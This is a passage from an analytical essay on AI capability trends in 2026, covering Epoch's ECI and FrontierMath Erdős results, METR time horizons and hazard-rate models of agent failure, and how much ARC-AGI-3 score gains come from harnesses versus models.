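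Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports one attempt at each of 68 problems by each of five models, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, finding a counterexample to problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All five used the same harness, which was more elaborate than the one for Tier 4 and let a model delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The difference in results therefore comes from the models.

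The gap between Astra and the other four models is hard to attribute to luck, even though it first rested on only two successes against none. Epoch gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four, always for less than $300. The other four models had failed in all eight of their attempts at those two problems.

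In the further attempts, which had a larger budget, Astra solved three more problems. Each solution cost between $363 and $1,384, above the benchmark's limit. Changing the model had raised the number solved from zero to two, and spending more on the same model raised it to five. Epoch's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced no solutions.

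Epoch concluded that such breakthroughs are "real but still fairly uncommon". The low scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task in itself. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many came from OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs, which showed that AI systems could solve more of these problems than Epoch's test suggested. But the proofs were produced outside Epoch's fixed protocol, so they don't show how much came from a better model and how much from more attempts or more computing power.

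### How fast the ECI has risen

Tier 4 and the Erdős problems cover only mathematics, but the broader ECI shows faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 table puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126.2. GPT-6 Astra's 167 is about 41 points higher, twice the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Epoch AI first estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It later divided the models by type instead of by date, and estimated 6 points a year for models that answer directly and 14 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate working first and began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. On either estimate, progress roughly doubled in speed at about the time many people in Silicon Valley began to worry that it was levelling off.

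Reasoning models also brought a sudden jump. In mid-September 2024, Epoch's fitted line for them was at 137.3, compared with about 132.6 for the older type, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same pattern, a jump followed by faster growth, in METR's time horizon and in an index of maths tests. Heavier use of reinforcement learning came with more inference compute, and Epoch could not separate their effects, so some of the jump may have come from letting models work for longer.

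Epoch found no acceleration on its fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which weakens the case that raw capability will keep leaping. WeirdML V2 is close to a test of raw capability because models get five attempts to submit working code for machine-learning tasks and have no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on maths and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

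### Telling a jump from a steep line

At 14 points a year, the best model gains almost five points every four months, enough for roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon by Epoch's rule of thumb. Users would therefore keep getting models that could do new things even if every model sat on the trend line. A jump is a score well above what the line predicts for that date. Later models should also stay above the old line if the cause is lasting, but the line should catch up with the jump if it came from a single unusual model.

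Epoch's analysis can be used to test the first part of this. For each date, it predicts the score of the next record-setting model, with a range that should contain the actual score nine times out of ten. For 3 September 2026, it predicted 165.3, with a range from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch had collected its data two days earlier, so Astra's score did not influence the prediction. Astra set a new record of 167, which was 1.7 points above the prediction, or about six weeks ahead of schedule. That is within the range, so by this test it was not a jump.

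A straight line still counts against the view that progress is fading, because it means yearly gains have not been shrinking. Epoch acknowledges the risk that developers tune models for particular benchmarks, which would make the line too steep.

Astra looks less exceptional on another broad measure than it does on maths. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave it 53 on its Intelligence Index. That was six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but the same as Claude Fable 5.1. noze also points out that Astra came last in OpenAI's published tables on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions.

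Scores on that index kept rising with later releases. In November 2026, on a newer version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as September's Astra. OpenAI's flagship therefore gained about five points in two and a half months, while its cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. These scores can't be converted into ECI points. Epoch's line predicted about 168 for a record-setting model released at that time, and only a score above 174 would have fallen outside the range.

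OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mostly emphasizes better documents, cleaner code and lower cost. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old one at less than a third of the cost. Those gains come from a new model, but they look more like better use of existing capability than a leap in the problems AI can solve.

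### Claude Mythos Preview: a step change or a catch-up?

The strongest disagreement about a single model concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic unveiled it in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and kept it from the public because of its skill at hacking. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. A graph by Ramez Naam, using Epoch's version, showed the model close to the trend, and Marcus used that graph to argue against panic.

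In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that Mythos would score about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, though he says this may be slightly too high. Epoch's trend line predicts 159.6 for early April, with a range from 156.7 to 164.2, so Mythos would be well inside the range. The estimate is converted from Anthropic's own scores, which are hard to compare with Epoch's published ones because Anthropic had added many private tests.

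Both descriptions can be right, because they compare Mythos with different models. Opus 4.6 had an ECI of 155.0, about two points below the line at its release. Mythos scored about six points higher two months later, a large step for Anthropic, since the line rises only a little over two points in that time. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March, so Mythos raised the industry's best score by only two or three points, an ordinary gain for the field as a whole.

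A general index could still miss a jump in one skill. Epoch tracks hacking in a separate cyber index and leaves many of those tests out of the general one. Todd, too, thought Mythos was ahead of the trend in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs code over many steps. He offered four possible reasons. The result could be a fluke, helped by Anthropic catching up after a slow period. Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. The model could have learned general skills for long tasks that would keep producing gains, or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible but didn't rule out any of the four.

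He also suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were above trend on the ECI. The next two were slightly above it. GPT-5.5 Pro came out in late April at 161.7, against a predicted 160.1. Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of the Mythos system, followed in June at 162.5, against a predicted 162.0. Epoch used both scores to fit the line, which pulls it towards them, so Astra's score is the fairer check. All three scores were within the predicted range. This favours the view that Mythos was a catch-up, at least in general capability.

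### What is known about training compute

Todd's main evidence for an unusual rise in training compute was that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to him that it was about five times larger. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that ten times the training compute adds eight to nine ECI points, so five times the compute would add about six. That matches the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, but the match is weak evidence, partly because price also depends on demand and chip supply.

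If Todd's explanation is correct, Mythos would show that a larger training run still produces a much better model. But further leaps would be less likely, because Anthropic would have used up an increase in compute that it might otherwise have spread over several releases, and the next fivefold increase would be much harder to pay for.

GPT-5 suggests that developers can make large gains without larger training runs. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in August 2025, while GPT-4.5 had scored 137.6 less than six months earlier. The gain must have come largely from better methods, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when the model is used.

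Developers have not published the training compute behind Mythos, Fable 5 or Astra. This leaves a serious gap in the case, because the ECI's straight line shows progress per year, not per unit of compute. If each year's 14 points required ten times the compute of the year before, returns to compute would be diminishing steeply, and progress would slow once developers could no longer afford the next increase. If better methods produced most of the gains, as they seem to have done for GPT-5, progress could continue at this rate for longer on the same budget.

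## The case that small gains in accuracy compound over long tasks

A small improvement in a model's accuracy on single steps can make the tasks it can finish much longer. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 steps without one. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises its single-step accuracy by less than a percentage point, but raises its chance of completing all 300 steps without a mistake to 74%.

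Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) build on this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They argue that tests of short questions can falsely suggest that progress is slowing, because an agent's economic value may depend on how long a task it can finish.

### From step accuracy to task length

Step accuracy, p, is the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. If p is the same at every step and one mistake ruins the task, the model completes two steps with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. To find the length at which success falls to some rate s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so the length H is:

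H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table gives H, in steps, for three success rates.

| Step accuracy | Mistakes per 10,000 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the length. The effect is small at low accuracy, where raising step accuracy from 50% to 60% only increases the 50% length from 1 step to 1.4.

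Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy per step, and the length of task it can complete half the time doubles with each generation. Its step accuracy has to rise to 71%, then 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2, which looks like a plateau on a chart of step accuracy, but the task length grows from 1 step to 32 over the same five generations.

The last two points require the model to halve its error rate, and the formula does not show how hard that is. If step errors fell as slowly as the prediction loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured, by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, the same increase would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by only 12%. Ho and colleagues' fits imply that ten times the compute multiplies METR's horizon by about four, which would require step errors to fall by about three quarters. The argument for compounding therefore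 depends on error rates continuing to fall by large fractions.

It also assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never repairs one. Sinha and colleagues note that LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck that includes a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Under these assumptions, the chance of success approaches zero as tasks get longer if the error rate stays fixed, but a low enough error rate makes success likely on a task of any given length.

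Real agents can violate the formula's assumptions. A model with 99% step accuracy that catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes performs like one with 99.9%, so the formula underestimates its success rate. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the formula overestimates the success rate.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test only how well a model carries out a simple plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn (one exchange with the model), they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The model never had to plan its next step or recall a fact from its training.

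The experiment used four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without intermediate working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns.

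Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law. Most of the models looked equally capable on the first turn, and differences emerged only over a longer run, which is good evidence for the central claim about short tests. Combining several answers from the same model did not reproduce the gain from using a larger one.

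### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate. The growing length of the conversation could have caused this, or the models could have been reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones, with a chosen share of them wrong.

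Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, and adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed almost perfectly accurate over a long correct history, but they too made more mistakes when the history contained wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Pretraining may explain it, since models learn to predict likely text, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

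Thinking, or intermediate working before each answer, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely one. Or they may work out each turn afresh, since their working did not refer back to earlier answers. For models that don't think, deleting the earlier history also reduced the effect, but telling them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

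Some of these remedies change the model and others change how it is used, so longer error-free runs can come from either.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without intermediate working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With thinking, the limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.990% and Claude's to about 99.948%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points, which almost no ordinary test could detect, would account for a fivefold difference in the length of task a model can complete.

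Those step accuracies are only inferred, and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real work offers many possible actions and often several correct plans. Their measure of success also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. Further training on such tasks might change the results. In principle, a model could also split the single-turn sum into parts and add them separately, which would greatly shorten the chain of steps.

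A programmer who needed a long sum would have the model write two lines of Python instead. Sinha and colleagues agree that tools can do some of the work, but argue that many steps are too fuzzy to hand to a program and that choosing the right tool also requires reliable execution. They found signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tests too, including online shopping and general research questions.

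### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Software projects don't divide neatly into steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by counting the minutes a person would need for the task. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, however far it has already got. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then:

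P(success) = 0.5^(t / T50)

T50, the agent's 50% horizon, acts like a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord thought such a pattern would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

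Ord judged that this curve fit METR's original 170 tasks about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two, though he did not run a formal comparison. If the curve is right, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

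A constant hazard fits people's results less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. This may be because people are better at repairing their mistakes. But Ord pointed out that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

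### METR's measurements and their limits

The early figures in this table come from METR's original task suite. GPT-4's value and the last two are estimates from the enlarged suite that METR introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
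| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – | – |

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded the figures for o3 and GPT-5 when GPT-5 came out. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, rounds the 50% figure for Opus 4.5 to 4 hours 50 minutes.

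In its original paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but added that growth may have accelerated since 2024. METR (2026) introduced the larger suite, used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models, and calculated shorter doubling times for recent years.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
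| from 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new figures, estimated growth of about ten times a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer be scaled up as quickly. By November 2026, Newsroom America was reporting a doubling time of four months.

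The choice of period greatly affects forecasts. Starting from 16 hours, an agent needs about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take ten months at the fastest rate in the table and two years at the slowest.

Revisions to the method have also changed individual estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes on the larger suite, although METR says the new estimates mostly lie within the old confidence intervals. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values in curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months.

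Human completion times are also uncertain. Fithian notes that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and both the horizons and the doubling time could be wrong.

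A more serious limit is that the suite could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Mythos on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee had written a month earlier that the chart "might be obsolete soon". By August METR still had no values for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and Fithian's history of the chart ends with Mythos. In their November update, which used longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

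The horizon series therefore supports rapid growth up to early 2026. It can't show whether the pace rose or fell over the following months, so the essay's prediction of a slowdown remains untested on this measure.

### Testing constant hazard against METR's data

If an agent's hazard is constant, its 50% horizon should be ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times its 80% horizon. All four ratios in the table are higher, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 is more than three times the predicted value.

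Under constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failure in each minute of a task, an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes should succeed on 80% of 93-minute tasks. METR estimated that Opus 4.5, which had that 50% horizon, reached 80% success only on 27-minute tasks. Constant hazard predicts a failure rate of about 6% at that length, rather than 20%. Opus 4.5 therefore did worse on short tasks than constant hazard would predict from its performance on long ones.

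Both horizons come from one fitted curve, so they aren't independent measurements. The type of curve METR uses gives a ratio of 4 between them when its slope β is 1, and a larger ratio when the curve is flatter. The original suite has few long tasks, so a handful of successes on them could flatten the curve for Opus 4.5 considerably. The ratios rise steadily from model to model, but four models are weak evidence for a trend.

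Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, which is separate evidence against constant hazard. A 30-minute task is 15 times as long as a 2-minute one, so under a constant hazard an agent that succeeded on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that allowed the hazard to change over the course of a task. It used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machines fail:

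P(success) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall time scale and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted value of k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord noted that k had changed little as models improved. Horizons grew because λ changed, which lowered the hazard at every point in the task.

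Even this curve doesn't easily explain Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon is 10.7 times its 80% horizon. With k at 0.6, the ratio should be 6.6, and a ratio of 10.7 would need a k of about 0.48. Yet the fitted k for Opus 4.5 was close to those of other models. Ord was "pretty puzzled" and suspected noise in the data.

### Does an agent get safer as it goes along?

A falling hazard could mean that an agent that gets through the early stages of a task has understood the job and is unlikely to fail later, which would be good news for long projects. The hazard can also appear to fall because some tasks are harder than others, even if it is constant on each task. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent succeeds on 73% of all 30-minute tasks, so a constant hazard across the whole set would predict 29%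 at two hours. The actual figure is 47%, because by then nearly all the successes come from easy tasks.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. When a log-logistic curve, the kind METR fits, has a slope below 1, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. At a slope of exactly 1, it could be constant or rising. So neither the ratios in the table nor the fitted values of k can show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

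Running the same task more than once can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of a 60-minute task of similar difficulty, so the share of 30-minute tasks that the agent passes twice should equal the share of 60-minute tasks that it passes once. In the invented example, both are 59%. The second share should be at least as large as the first if the hazard falls during a task, and no larger if it rises.

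Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, with hundreds of variations, and never found clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five frontier models in the older data, the comparison pointed towards a rising hazard. Results from the newer data were mixed. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten frontier models showed a clear rise.

Zhao cites a related analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that gives a simpler check. Under a constant hazard, an agent's horizon should be four times shorter when it must succeed four times in a row than when it must succeed once. On average, it was only about 2.4 times shorter.

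A rising hazard would fit the running-sum experiment, in which mistakes led to more mistakes. But difficulty may instead grow faster than human working time, and METR's data can't be used to separate these explanations because nobody has run the same task at several lengths. Zhao's result also depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao says he checked the proofs and results himself.

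Zhao reports a simpler finding that matters more for the compounding argument. All of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Random slips should make an agent succeed on some attempts and fail on others. This agreement suggests that many failures come from something the agent can't do, although a faulty task or nearly identical runs would also make the results agree.

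Small gains in step accuracy can improve an agent only up to a point. They would help most with tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. But GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks that take people around two hours, and those tasks probably required a better method or an ability it lacked.

### Is 50% success too low a bar?

Marcus has objected that a 50% success rate is far too low for most uses. The table gives task lengths at higher success rates for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which is about METR's lower bound for Mythos.

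| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

Marcus is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't make an agent dependable for 16-hour jobs. On either curve, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person minutes or less.

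Exact 99% horizons are little more than guesses, since METR has never measured them. METR says that measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Ord found that a Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the type of curve METR uses, even though both fit the available data about equally well. He called such horizons "deeply uncertain".

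METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to estimate, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. In its original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If the ratios between horizons stay fixed, models reach a given task length later under a stricter standard, but their horizons grow at the same rate. If the chance of failure is also the same in each minute of a task, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That is about three and a half years at the original doubling rate, or 18 months at the fastest recent one.

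Results from 2025 models cast doubt on whether the ratios stay fixed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.8-fold. That implies doubling times of about four months and eleven months, respectively. Both rest on noisy estimates for two models, but the 80% doubling time matters to anyone who needs work done right most of the time.

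The choice of success rate also affects how accurate forecasts look in hindsight. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo noted that the fastest growth curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model would reach four hours that year. Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes in November. Someone looking only at its 50% horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, might have thought the forecast was on track.

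A 50% success rate is most useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. If tests can show whether a program works, a user can discard bad attempts and try again. If the attempts were independent, five tries would raise a 50% chance of success to 97%. But retries can't help with tasks an agent fails every time. On the two-hour tasks, GPT-5's success rate would level off at about two thirds, however often it tried.

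When results are hard to check, a user may not know which attempts to discard. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like this may have no clear line between a correct step and a mistake, which makes it hard to define the step accuracy that is supposed to compound.

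## How much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the system around it

When an agent fails a task on every attempt, either a better model or a better harness might help it succeed. Separating the two effects requires comparing different models in the same harness and different harnesses around the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented case because many people ran the same few models through different harnesses in 2026.

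On ARC Prize's standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 62.7% in September (GPT-6 Astra). Astra then reached 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Both gains are large, but their sizes, 62 and 37 points, don't measure the separate contributions of the model and the harness.

### What the games test

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, select a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player must work them out by acting and watching what changes. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them could finish.

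The score depends on how few actions the player takes. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system scores (h / a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. Official runs stop at five times the human number, where finishing a level earns only 4%. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean that a model understood nothing.

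ARC Prize published 25 games and uses another 55 "semi-private" games for official scores. The paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder, so small differences between scores on the two sets mean little.

### Why the two gains cannot be added

Splitting the total gain fairly between model and harness requires four scores, one for each of the two models in each of the two harnesses. The three Astra and Opus figures don't include a score for Opus 4.6 with comparable memory features.

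Two sources together give a rough version of the full comparison for two other OpenAI models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the models' official scores, and NVIDIA's *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* gives their scores in NOOA, a harness that lets a model write Python and keep a long-term memory.

| Model | Standard harness, semi-private games | NOOA, public games |
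|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 85.1% |

The gain from the top left of the table to the bottom right is 84.7 points. If the model changes first, it adds 7.4 points and the harness adds the other 77.3. If the harness changes first, it adds 49.8 points and the model adds 34.9. The model's share is 9% or 41%, depending only on the order. These figures are approximate because the scores come from different sets of games, but Sol scored just 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, so the choice of games can't explain most of the gap.

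The gains from the model and from the system around it depend on each other. Memory lets a model keep what it has worked out about a game, and a better model works out more that is worth keeping.

Astra's results show the same dependence. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate work the model does. The Provider Adapter is the harness with OpenAI's memory features.

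| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter barely change with reasoning effort, partly because they are too close to 100% to rise much, so testing only with that adapter would suggest that effort hardly matters. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column could be noise. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the other column, where Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

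Comparing models by their headline figures can also be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

### Did the standard harness hold models back?

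OpenAI examined Sol's runs after its low official score and found two causes in the harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and short notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between turns, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

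OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but the explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with it. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

Whether this counts as a gain from better use depends on the starting point. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex both preserve it. For someone using those products, the two settings add nothing new, and the standard harness removes reasoning the model had learned to rely on. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying that it uses one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. It also argues that a truly general system should be able to cope with a minimal interface.

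A common interface can still suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, compared with Sol's previous record of 7.8%, and that ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning. But Sol scored 38.3% with the two settings changed, which suggests that memory could account for much of its deficit. That score came from the public games and Opus 5's came from the semi-private ones, so comparing them doesn't establish which model reasons better.

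### Records set by harnesses, and how long they lasted

Before ARC-AGI-3, the ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Harnesses repeatedly set records on these puzzles, but newer models soon beat those records.

Jeremy Berman's system for ARC-AGI-2 had a model write instructions in plain English, then repeatedly improved them. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, it scored 29.4% in September 2025 for $3,648. Eric Pang's system had a model build up a library of Python programs, and scored 26.0% for $476. Gemini 3 Pro and its Deep Think version had overtaken both by 18 November, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

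Johan Land's system scored 72.9% in January 2026. It gave each puzzle to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, let them write and run code, and used models as judges to choose among the answers. It cost about $39 a puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% the following month for about a dollar a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched Land's score in September without a harness.

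Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of agents that search the literature, run calculations and review one another's arguments, had a similar lead on FrontierMath Tier 4. It scored 48%, or 23 of the 48 private problems in the original test, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro working alone. Running several agents uses more inference compute than a single attempt, so the gain does not come only from better organisation. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% with Epoch's simple harness in June 2026, but Epoch had corrected the test by then, so the size of Fable 5's lead is uncertain.

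In three of these cases, a single model overtook the system within about two months. The harnesses were still useful because they gave their users an early look at what the next models would do, though at a higher price per problem.

### What each part of a harness adds

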